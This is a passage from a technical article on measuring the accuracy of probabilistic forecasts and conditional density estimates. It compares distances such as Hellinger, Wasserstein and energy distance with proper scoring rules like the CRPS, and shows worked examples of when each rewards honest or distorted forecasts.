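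In the third experiment, each outcome is a point in the plane. The true distribution is a round cloud at x = 0 and becomes an arc as x rises to 1. Kanazawa and Gupta trained DN+ on 3,000 points, took 100,000 draws at each test input and reported only HD. The mean HD over all inputs was 0.106, and the worst was 0.135, at x = 1.

Two normal distributions with equal spread have an HD of 0.106 when their means are 0.3 standard deviations apart. An HD of this size limits the error in the probability of any event to 15 percentage points. Part of the 0.106 is sampling noise, and how much depends on the grid. A perfect forecast would score about 0.035 if 1,000 cells held nearly all the probability, and about 0.08 if 5,000 cells did.

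### Averaging over inputs

A regression forecast has a separate distance from the truth at every input, and a benchmark has to combine them. *CINDES* (2025), a paper on estimating densities with neural networks, measures error by averaging a chosen divergence over the input distribution, so common inputs count more. An even grid, such as Kanazawa and Gupta's, counts all parts of the range equally. Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Density Estimation with Neural Networks*, sampled ten inputs uniformly between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which leaves out the extreme inputs, where training data are scarcest and forecasts are usually worst.

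The spread of the true distribution can matter more than the choice of inputs. Suppose a benchmark has 100 inputs, 90 with a true standard deviation of 1 and 10 with a true standard deviation of 10. Method A matches the true distribution exactly at the 90 low-noise inputs, but its mean is off by half a standard deviation at the 10 high-noise inputs. Method B is exact at the high-noise inputs, but its mean is off by half a standard deviation at the low-noise ones.

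| Average over the 100 inputs | Method A, wrong at 10 noisy inputs | Method B, wrong at 90 quiet inputs | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | B |
| Squared energy distance | 0.140 | 0.126 | B |
| ED | 0.118 | 0.337 | A |
| HD | 0.018 | 0.158 | A |
| JSD | 0.021 | 0.188 | A |

A noisy input counts ten times as much as a quiet one in W1 and the squared energy distance, and about three times as much in ED. JSD and HD count every input equally. The choice between the methods depends on whether an error of five units at a noisy input matters ten times as much as an error of half a unit at a quiet one. If it does not, W1 can be divided by the true standard deviation at each input, and method A is then better, by 0.05 to 0.45.

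Neither of Kanazawa and Gupta's one-output problems has this difficulty. The true standard deviation is 0.4 everywhere in the normal problem and varies only between 0.65 and 0.83 in the three-curve problem.

The table also shows that averaging ED and averaging its square can rank the same two methods differently. Method B has the lower root of the average squared distance (0.355, against 0.374 for method A), but A has the lower average distance by a wide margin. The average distance can never exceed the root of the average squared distance, and the difference between their squares is the variance of the distance across inputs. This variance is large for method A because it fails completely at a few inputs and nowhere else, and averaging the distances plays down such failures. The same holds for JSD and the JS divergence, and for HD and HD². Researchers should state which average they report,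 and the distance at the worst input, which Kanazawa and Gupta gave for their two-output problem, is worth adding.

### Benchmarks built on simulated densities

Rothfuss and colleagues built their simulators to resemble financial returns, with features such as sudden jumps and skewed distributions. They chose HD because it is symmetric and its range from 0 to 1 makes it easy to interpret. HD was also better suited to averaging across simulators. Two of the simulators had conditional standard deviations 12 to 20 times smaller than those of a third simulator, so an average of W1 over the three would have mostly reflected the third.

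The small spreads caused failures that were clear from the HD values. The networks started from a density far wider than the true one, which they could not fit within 1,000 passes through the data. Rescaling the data to a standard deviation of 1 before training solved the problem.

Rothfuss and colleagues compared two neural networks with four kernel-based methods, averaging the Hellinger distance over five random seeds. On the simulator with the largest spread, a kernel density method did better with few training points, and the networks matched it at 6,000. On the other two simulators, the networks consistently did better. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, because Rothfuss and colleagues added random noise to the training data to prevent overfitting and chose the amount of noise by the Hellinger distance on their simulated densities. A fair benchmark needs separate simulators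 for tuning and testing, because a known true density is so convenient to tune against.

More recent benchmarks rely largely on real data, where these distances can't be computed because the true distribution is unknown. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) tested models pretrained on many small datasets, using 39 real datasets and scores that need only observed outcomes. It used a known density only as an illustration, with two normal peaks whose positions, widths and weights changed with the input. The pretrained model TabPFN-2.5 recovered both peaks from 200 training points, while two older methods needed more data and still produced false peaks. Izbicki and Rodrigues compared the curves by eye. Narrow false peaks would increase HD and JSD sharply but barely change W1 and ED.

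A known truth can also improve training. Developers often pretrain time-series models on synthetic series and compare each forecast with the single future that the generator produced. In *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models*, Biswas and El Karoui (2026) instead compared it with the generator's whole conditional distribution. This leaves the average training signal unchanged but removes the noise from sampling a single future. On series from Gaussian processes, their models matched or improved on the usual loss with 10% to 40% fewer training steps, at sizes from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters.

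### Simulator runs as the truth

Hsu and colleagues tested their method, Variational Streaming Flow, on chaotic systems, using simulator runs as the true distribution. One was the Lorenz system, three equations derived as a simplified model of convection. They ran the equations 100 times from each starting state, each time drawing one parameter at random from a narrow range and hiding it from the forecaster. The runs stay close together during the few steps the forecaster sees and separate later. They held out six of the 40 starting states (15%) for the test.

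They treated each run as a single point with one component for every coordinate at every step. A forecast of 2,500 steps therefore has 7,500 components. Their energy distance is the squared form without self-pairs. Variational Streaming Flow had the lowest W1 and energy distance over 1,000 steps, but over 2,500 steps the two distances picked different winners:

| Method | W1 | Squared energy distance |
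|---|---|---|
| Block diffusion, which generates several future states together | 76.5 ± 3.2 | 34.8 ± 11.9 |
| Variational Streaming Flow | 85.7 ± 7.3 | 12.0 ± 2.7 |
| Autoregressive diffusion, which generates one state at a time | 96.6 ± 2.5 | 12.4 ± 0.5 |

Block diffusion produced futures that were too similar to one another, and W1 can be lower for such forecasts than for a perfect one when there are few draws in many dimensions. Suppose the truth has d independent components, each with standard deviation σ. Two independent draws are then about σ√(2d) apart. With 100 draws on each side, even the best pairing leaves draws almost this far apart, so a perfect forecast has a W1 of about 1.41σ√d. A collapsed forecast, with every draw at the true mean, is only σ√d from each true draw, so its W1 is 29% lower. The squared energy distance without self-pairs averages zero for the perfect forecast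 and is 0.59σ√d for the collapsed one.

The effect is probably weaker for a Lorenz run because its components are not independent, but it is still a likely reason for the disagreement. The fast approximation that Hsu and colleagues used for W1 is unlikely to be a reason, because with their setting it can raise W1 by at most 0.46 once the calculation has converged.

The energy distance hardly separates Variational Streaming Flow from autoregressive diffusion, even though the futures generated by autoregressive diffusion drift away from the paths that the Lorenz system can follow. This drift was clear in a plot of a few futures.

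*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares 1,000 generated trajectories of 1,024 points from each of four models with 100 reference trajectories, which hold a hundred times as much data as the training set. It computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two CDFs, once for the values and once for the increments, which avoids comparing whole trajectories as points with thousands of components. The increments matter because shuffling the points of a perfect trajectory changes the distribution of its increments but not of its values. This test needs far fewer trajectories than a comparison of whole trajectories, but it can miss errors in longer patterns.

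### When four measures agree

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking large chemical reaction networks and rare events by neural networks*, checked whether the choice of measure mattered. Their network gives the probability of every combination of molecule counts in a system of chemical reactions. They trained it with three different loss functions on a genetic switch, in which two genes inhibit each other. The truth came from 10,000 trajectories simulated with the Gillespie algorithm, which simulates the reactions one at a time. Total variation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance showed a consistent trend across the three versions, so they used the Hellinger distance as the representative measure.

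HD and the JS divergence were almost certain to agree, because each bounds the other within narrow limits. All four measures compare probabilities one count at a time and ignore how far apart the counts are, so the test does not show whether W1 or ED would give the same ranking. Suppose two stable states of the switch differ by 50 molecules, and the network gives one of them a probability of 26% instead of 25% and lowers the other's by the same amount. HD is then only about 0.01, but the mean count is wrong by half a molecule, so W1 is at least 0.5.

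Weng and colleagues also report that HD, averaged over the separate distributions of the genes and proteins, stayed around 0.02 for most of the simulated time. With 10,000 reference trajectories, sampling noise alone gives an HD of about 0.027 for a protein count spread over 60 values, and less than 0.004 for a gene with two states. The reported value may therefore be mostly noise in the reference, in which case it cannot be used to rank methods this accurate.

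HD was a sensible choice for their other task, finding rare states. In a system that spends nearly all its time with high molecule counts, a network that misses a second peak holding 0.1% of the probability has an HD of 0.022. Weng and colleagues found that adding random states to the training samples recovered such a peak and reduced HD.

For still rarer states, they stopped using a distance. In their largest one-dimensional system, the low-count region has a probability of about 4.75 in a million. They extrapolated this value from smaller systems because a million simulated trajectories would contain only about five examples. Missing the region entirely would give a Hellinger distance of 0.0015, well below the sampling floor, so they compared the region's estimated probability with the extrapolated value instead.

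## What can be measured when only one outcome per forecast is observed

A weather service has a forecast F and one outcome y for each day. It can replace the unknown truth G with a distribution that puts all its probability on y, calculate the distance from F, and average over many days. This works for the energy distance, but only without the square root. With the Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and Wasserstein distances, a wrong forecast gets the lowest average.

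### A forecaster who believes in a 25% chance of rain

Suppose the probability of rain is 25% and the forecaster knows it. The forecaster may announce any probability q, and wants to minimize the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

Under W1, a rainy day costs 1 − q, because the probability on "dry" has to move one unit. A dry day costs q. The average is

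$$0.25(1-q)+0.75q=0.25+0.5q,$$

which is lowest at q = 0. The best strategy is to deny any chance of rain.

HD² is one minus the overlap, so it is 1 − √q on a rainy day and 1 − √(1 − q) on a dry one. With a 25% chance of rain, its average is lowest when 0.25√q + 0.75√(1 − q) is largest. This sum is the dot product of the fixed vector (0.25, 0.75) with (√q, √(1 − q)), which has length 1 for every q. It is therefore largest when the two vectors point the same way, which requires √q/√(1 − q) = 1/3. Then q/(1 − q) = 1/9, so q = 10%.

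The JS divergence equals the entropy of the equal mixture minus the average entropy of the two distributions, and a known outcome has no entropy. The mixture gives rain a probability of (1 + q)/2 on a rainy day and q/2 on a dry one. With h for the entropy of a coin, the average cost is

$$0.25\,h\!\left(\tfrac{1+q}{2}\right)+0.75\,h\!\left(\tfrac q2\right)-\tfrac12h(q).$$

Its derivative is zero when

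$$0.25\log\frac{1-q}{1+q}+0.75\log\frac{2-q}{q}=\log\frac{1-q}{q},$$

and a numerical solution gives q ≈ 11.5%.

Between 0 and 1, the forecast's CDF is 1 − q, while the outcome's CDF is 0 on a rainy day and 1 on a dry one. The squared energy distance is twice the squared gap between them, which is 2(1 − q)² on a rainy day and 2q² on a dry one. If the true chance of rain is 25%, the average is 0.5(1 − q)² + 1.5q². Its derivative, −(1 − q) + 3q, is zero at q = 25%, so reporting the true probability gives the smallest average distance.

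Taking the square root undoes this. The energy distance is √2(1 − q) on a rainy day and √2q on a dry one, which is W1 times a constant, so the best forecast is again 0%. It is also 0% for the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances, which are square roots too. For HD, raising q slightly above zero increases the dry days' contribution to the average by about 0.53√q and reduces the rainy days' contribution by only about 0.125√q.

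| Penalty | Best report | Average penalty for the best report | Average penalty for an honest 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0% | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| HD² | 10% | 0.209 | 0.225 |
| JS divergence, in bits | 11.5% | 0.228 | 0.241 |
| Squared energy distance | 25% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| ED | 0% | 0.354 | 0.530 |
| HD | 0% | 0.250 | 0.451 |
| JSD, base 2 | 0% | 0.250 | 0.464 |

The same problem occurs with numerical outcomes. Under W1, a forecaster minimises the average penalty by putting all the probability on the median. If the temperature has the distribution N(14, 2²), the forecast "exactly 14 degrees" has an average penalty of 1.60, compared with 2.26 for the correct forecast. HD needs bins here, and by the dot-product argument the best report gives bin i a probability proportional to pᵢ², where pᵢ is its true probability. With narrow bins and a truth of N(0, 1), that report is a normal forecast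 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Collecting data for more days does not help, because each day still has its own G and only one outcome.

### Why the squared energy distance is the exception

Take two forecasts, with draws X₁ and X₂. Subtracting their squared energy distances from G gives

$$\mathrm{ED}^2(F_1,G)-\mathrm{ED}^2(F_2,G)=2\,\mathbb{E}|X_1-Y|-2\,\mathbb{E}|X_2-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X_1-X_1'|+\mathbb{E}|X_2-X_2'|.$$

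When two forecasts are compared by their energy distances to the true distribution G, the term E|Y−Y′| is the same for both and cancels. The remaining terms either don't involve Y or are averages over Y, so replacing Y with the observed y gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two distances. This difference is linear in G, which means its value for G is the average of its values for single outcomes drawn from G.

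HD² contains √g, and averaging a square root generally gives a different result from taking the square root of the average. The absolute value in W1 causes the same problem at every threshold where the outcome can fall on either side.

The cancelled term is also why the distance itself cannot be estimated. Estimating E|Y−Y′| requires two independent outcomes from the same G, and each day provides only one.

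### Proper scoring rules and the CRPS

A scoring rule assigns a penalty s(F, y) to the forecast F when the outcome is y, and s(F, G) is the average penalty when y comes from G. The rule is proper if s(G, G) ≤ s(F, G) for all F and G, and strictly proper if equality holds only for F = G. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. The Brier score for a forecast probability q of rain is (q − y)², which is half the squared energy distance in the example.

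The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to numerical outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\left(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

The indicator **1**{y ≤ x} is the CDF of a distribution with all its probability on y, so the CRPS is the Cramér distance between the forecast and the outcome. At each x, the indicator has mean G(x) and variance G(x)(1 − G(x)). The average squared gap is therefore the squared gap to the mean plus the variance:

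$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F,Y)=\int(F-G)^2dx+\int G(1-G)\,dx.$$

The second integral is the average score of a perfect forecast and does not depend on F. Subtracting it leaves the score divergence, s(F, G) − s(G, G), which for the CRPS is the Cramér distance. The integral is the same for any two forecasts of G, so the difference in their mean CRPS estimates the difference in their Cramér distances from G. If G changes daily, it estimates the average of that difference over the days.

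Similarly, the score divergence of the logarithmic score, −log f(y), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When Diks and colleagues compare two forecasts, the unknown average of log g(Y) cancels. The table shows both scores applied to the three wrong forecasts of N(0, 1).

| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Excess over the truth (Cramér distance) | Excess logarithmic score (Kullback–Leibler, in nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
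| Truth | 0.564 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted | 0.634 | 0.070 | 0.125 |
| Too-wide | 0.592 | 0.028 | 0.128 |
| Stray mass at 20 | 0.566 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

With real data, a user can estimate the first column but cannot know that 0.564 is the best attainable value. The two proper scores also rank the too-wide and shifted forecasts differently. The too-wide forecast is clearly better by the CRPS, while the shifted one is slightly better by the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements persist even with infinite data.

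Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 1991 result by Csiszár that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only f-divergence that comes from a proper score, so HD², the JS divergence and total variation do not. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a score divergence is symmetric only if its score has the same form as the CRPS, possibly with another suitable function in place of |x − y|.

### How many outcomes a comparison needs

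The shifted forecast's CRPS exceeds the perfect forecast's by 0.070 on average, but the daily difference has a standard deviation of about 0.29. The average gap therefore takes nearly 70 independent days to reach twice its standard error. The usual check, the Diebold–Mariano test, divides the mean score difference by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. Forecasts made several days ahead have overlapping errors, so the standard error must allow for correlation between neighbouring days.

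Telling similar forecasts apart takes far more data. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, drew outcomes from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 3 and gave each forecaster 300 training values per outcome. With 1,000 outcomes, the mean CRPS ranked a log-normal forecast above a normal forecast with estimated parameters, although the truth was normal. The logarithmic score ranked them correctly. When the truth was a skewed Gumbel distribution, the CRPS ranked the true distribution third. With a million outcomes, the scores gave the expected order, but many differences were still not significant at the 95% level. A mean score without a confidence interval is therefore weak evidence for a small improvement.

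### Several outcomes from the same distribution

Sometimes a user has k outcomes that plausibly share one G, such as 30 summers at one place in a stable climate. Their empirical distribution, Ĝₖ, is a better substitute for G than one value. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call a divergence d k-proper if

$$\mathbb{E}\,d(G,\hat G_k)\le\mathbb{E}\,d(F,\hat G_k)$$

for all F and G, where the average is over sets of k independent outcomes from G. They prove that every score divergence is k-proper for every k. The divergence between F and Ĝₖ is the mean score of F over the k outcomes, minus a term that depends only on Ĝₖ. The first part averages to s(F, G), which is lowest at F = G, and the second part is the same for every forecast.

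W1 fails this test. If G is uniform between 0 and 1 and we observe one outcome, a forecast of exactly ½ has an average W1 of 1/4, lower than the true distribution's 1/3. For larger numbers of outcomes k, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues used a forecast with equal probability on the k points i/(k + 1), which are the average positions of k sorted uniform draws. In their simulations, this forecast had a lower average W1 than the true distribution for k up to 25. The margin is small by k = 25, where both distances average about 0.06, but it always favors a forecast that is too concentrated.

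Their counterexample for HD uses two categories, rain and no rain, with a true rain probability of 25%. A forecast of 10% gets a lower average HD than the honest forecast for k = 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10. For k = 2, the 10% forecast averages 0.301 and the honest forecast 0.319. For k = 4, the honest forecast does better, averaging 0.175 against 0.227, because one rainy day in four matches 25% exactly. The ranking therefore depends on which frequencies k outcomes can produce.

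W1 and HD can be defended because these errors shrink as the number of outcomes k grows. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that a divergence is asymptotically proper, meaning that the inequality holds in the limit of large k, if d(G, Ĝₖ) stays bounded and falls to zero as k grows. W1 meets this condition when the mean is finite, and HD meets it for categorical outcomes. For the rain forecaster under W1, the best report with k outcomes is the median of the observed frequency. The median of a binomial count is less than one outcome from its mean, so the best report is within 1/k of the true probability. With 100 days that share one probability, the difference is less than one percentage point. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues still advise against relying on the limit, because the application usually fixes k and it is hard to tell whether k is large enough.

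Thorarinsdottir and colleagues applied the Cramér distance to 15 climate models, using the highest temperature of each year from 1961 to 1990 in 154 grid boxes covering much of Europe. For the observations they used two re-analyses, ERA-40 and NCEP-1, which reconstruct past weather from historical data. Three models (ECHAM5/MPI-OM, GFDL-CM2.1 and MRI-CGCM2.3.2) were about as far from the re-analyses as the re-analyses were from each other. They regard this as the best result one could reasonably hope for. Ranking the models by the squared error in the mean gave a similar order, which suggests that errors in the mean accounted for much of the difference between models.

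A proper score accounts for noise in the observations, but the comparison in this study is still biased because each model supplied only 30 values. Sampling error in those values adds to the measured distance, and adds more for models with a wider spread. For a normal distribution, the extra Cramér distance is about 0.019 standard deviations. That is too little to matter for the worst models but could change the order of close ones.

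*Dynamic factor and double PCA models for partially observed survival curves* (Aastveit, Lenkoski and Thorarinsdottir, 2026) forecasts how quickly holiday rentals in 500 markets fill up, and uses the same distance to compare each predicted booking curve with the observed one. At a horizon of 30 days, a standard trend method had the lowest average distance, 0.046, compared with 0.063 for the best of the paper's own models. At 150 days, the trend method averaged 2.352 and the best of the paper's models averaged 0.568.

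### Training a model on a few outcomes

The bias matters more in training than in evaluation, because an optimiser moves towards whichever forecast minimises the penalty. Bellemare and colleagues studied a model that forecasts a yes/no event with probability θ when the true probability is θ*. Each training step draws m outcomes, calculates W1 between the forecast and the observed frequency θ̂, and moves θ to reduce it.

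For a yes-or-no event, W1 is |θ − θ̂|, where θ is the forecast probability and θ̂ is the event's frequency in m observed outcomes. Its slope in θ is +1 when θ is above θ̂ and −1 when θ is below. With m = 1, the average slope is 1 − 2θ* for every θ between 0 and 1, where θ* is the true probability. In the rain example, θ* is 0.25 and the average slope is +0.5, so training pushes θ down to 0. With larger m, training settles at the median of θ̂ instead of its mean, θ*. For θ* = 0.6 and m = 6, the median is 2/3. For θ* = 0.9 and m = 5, it is 1, so the model gives probability 1 to an event that happens 90% of the time.

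Their theorem also shows that no fixed m removes the bias. For every m there is a pair θ* and θ for which the average slope is wrong by at least 2e⁻², or about 0.27. For m ≥ 2, the proof sets θ* = (m − 1)/m and places θ between θ* and 1. The correct slope is +1, but with probability (1 − 1/m)ᵐ, θ̂ equals 1 and gives a slope of −1. That probability is at least ¼, so the error in this example is at least 0.5.

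The theorem is compatible with the defence that W1 becomes valid with more outcomes, because the worst case in its proof changes with m: θ* and θ both get closer to 1 as m grows. For a fixed truth and a fixed forecast, Bellemare and colleagues prove in an appendix that the slope of the sample W1 converges to the correct one as m grows, provided the two CDFs do not coincide over a stretch of outcomes. A moderate m therefore gives good gradient directions when the forecast is far from the truth. The directions become unreliable near the end of training, when the forecast is close to the truth, and for events that are almost certain.

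The Cramér distance has no such bias. Its slope with respect to θ is 2∫(F − Ĝ)F′dx, where F′ is the rate at which the forecast CDF changes with θ. This slope is linear in the sample's CDF Ĝ, whose average is G, so the average slope equals the slope computed with G itself. Bellemare and colleagues show that among the integrals of |F − G|ᵖ, only the one with p = 2 has unbiased slopes.

Bellemare et al. (2017) trained a neural network to forecast the release year of songs, between 1922 and 2011, using 90 features. Training on the sample W1 gave significantly worse results than training on the Cramér distance, even when the test measure was the sample W1. The network trained on the Cramér distance also had the lowest root mean squared error, but its logarithmic score was slightly worse than that of the network trained on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

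### Scoring only the extremes

A bank may want to score forecasts only on days with extreme outcomes, but this makes a proper score improper. Diks and colleagues compare a standard normal forecast with a Student t forecast that has five degrees of freedom and is rescaled to the same variance. The t density is higher everywhere below about −2.5, so if the bank counts the logarithmic score only for losses beyond that point, the t forecast scores better on every loss counted, even if the truth is normal.

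Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen produced the same failure with the CRPS. When they kept only outcomes above the 97.5% quantile of the normal true distribution, a Gumbel forecast with a deliberately heavy upper tail scored best, although it scored worst over all outcomes.

The remedy is to score every day but change the score. Diks and colleagues propose a censored score, which uses the density when the outcome falls in the region of interest and otherwise the probability that the forecast gave to all outcomes outside the region. A forecast that exaggerates the tail is then penalised on ordinary days. For the CRPS, a user can weight the squared CDF gap by a function of x, which emphasises chosen thresholds without discarding any outcome.

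### Pooling outcomes and the histogram of F(y)

Two further checks combine many days and produce a distance that is zero when the two distributions being compared are identical. One compares the average of all the forecasts with the distribution of all the outcomes. The other calculates F(y) for each day, the forecast probability of an outcome at or below the one that occurred, and compares these values with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The values follow that distribution if every forecast is correct and continuous. The histogram of these values has a ∪ shape when forecasts are too narrow, a ∩ shape when they are too wide, and a slope when they are too high or too low.

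Wick and colleagues summarize the histogram as a single number. They calculate W1 between the distribution of the F(y) values and the uniform distribution, and report 1 − 2·W1 as an accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1 because W1 is at most ½. The shifted forecast has an accuracy of 0.72, the too-wide forecast 0.87 and the stray-mass forecast 0.99. Moving the stray mass from 20 to 2,000 doesn't change the accuracy, because F(y) is a probability, not a distance. For whole-number outcomes such as sales, F jumps at each possible outcome, so they draw a random value within the jump at the observed one. If the forecast gives zero sales a probability of 75%, a day without sales contributes a random number between 0 and 0.75.

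Sampling error also keeps the average accuracy below 1, even for a perfect method. Over n independent days, such a method has an average W1 of about 0.31/√n, so its accuracy over 100 days averages only about 0.94.

Apart from sampling noise, the HD² between the histogram and the uniform distribution is a lower limit on the mean HD² of the forecasts. On any one day, the change of variable u = F(y) leaves HD unchanged, so the HD between the day's distribution of u and the uniform distribution equals the HD between F and G. Pooling the days averages the distributions of u, and the HD² between that average and the uniform distribution cannot exceed the mean of the daily HD² values. The same reasoning covers the JS and Kullback–Leibler divergences. For the latter, Diks and colleagues describe a version that also transforms u to a normal scale.

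The lower limit can be zero for poor forecasts, as in the forecasting game of Gneiting and colleagues, where the truth is N(μ, 1) with a new μ each day. The table compares a perfect forecaster, one who ignores μ, and one who issues the correct forecasts on the wrong days.

| Forecast | Average forecast against pooled outcomes | Histogram of F(y) | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(μ, 1), the truth | Identical | Flat | 0.564 |
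| N(0, 2), with variance 2, every day | Identical | Flat | 0.798 |
| N(μ′, 1), with μ′ from an unrelated day | Identical | ∪-shaped | 1.032 |

Neither error can be detected from the pooled outcomes. The histogram reveals the shuffled forecasts but not the uninformed ones, whose mean HD² is 0.10. The CRPS separates all three forecasters, but it shows that the uninformed forecasts are wrong only if the perfect forecaster is in the comparison. Wick and colleagues similarly warn that in retail, a flat histogram over all products can hide failures in one store or product group, so they plot the share of outcomes below each forecast quantile separately for each group.

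### Outcomes with several components

For a vector of outcomes, such as wind at ten places, the counterpart of the CRPS is the energy score, on which Kanazawa and Gupta trained their network. With ‖·‖ for straight-line distance, it is

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\|X-y\|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|.$$

The energy score is strictly proper when the mean distances are finite, and its score divergence is half the squared energy distance. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes that scoring the components separately cannot detect errors in the dependence between them.

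The energy score responds only weakly to wrong dependence. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) reports a study by Pinson and Tastu in which forecasting no correlation when the true correlation was perfect changed the score by only 7%. In the example of temperature and electricity demand, forecasting a correlation of −0.9 when the true correlation is 0.9 raises the expected score from 0.827 to 0.946, or 14%. For comparison, in one dimension, an error of half a standard deviation in the mean raises the CRPS by 12%.

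Percentage differences in score can make a scoring rule look worse at distinguishing forecasts than it is. The denominator includes the unpredictability of the outcome, which cancels when two forecasts cover the same days, so the power of a comparison depends on the score difference relative to its standard error. Alexander and colleagues also cite simulations by Ziel and Berk in which the energy score performed best.

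The variogram score targets dependence directly. For each pair of components it compares the observed difference with the one the forecast expects:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\left(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\right)^2,$$

where the weights wᵢⱼ are not negative. With p = ½, reversing the correlation in the temperature and demand example multiplies the expected score by about 7.6. The price is a blind spot. If a forecast is too high by the same amount in every component, the differences do not change and neither does the score, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

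Alexander and colleagues compared the energy and variogram scores on eight-dimensional models fitted to commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates from 1991 to 2018. They treated each of eight models in turn as the truth, and the variogram score with p = ½ identified the right model better than the energy score did. However, the variogram score does not always improve more than the energy score when forecasts improve. Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, rearranged calibrated weather samples to restore the links between components. In forecasts of a single variable at many places, this improved the energy score by 1.08% to 2.02% and the variogram score by 5.45% to 7.97%. In a study of wind and temperature at 24 stations, the largest gains in spatial dependence were slightly greater in the energy score (3.98%) than in the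 variogram score (3.69%).

If the forecast has a joint density, the logarithmic score can also be used. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, forecast five weather variables at 96 Korean stations, then removed the correlations while keeping the distribution of each variable fixed. The logarithmic score worsened by 2.3 to 4.6 nats per station. Two of the variables were air pressure at the station and at sea level, which rise and fall almost together. Without the correlations, the forecast standard deviation of their difference was 9 times as large one hour ahead and 32 times as large two days ahead. How much the dependence matters varies with the quantity the user needs. For a rare combination of heat and dryness, removing or replacing the learned correlations changed the Brier score by between −4.2% and +0.7%,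 mostly improving it.
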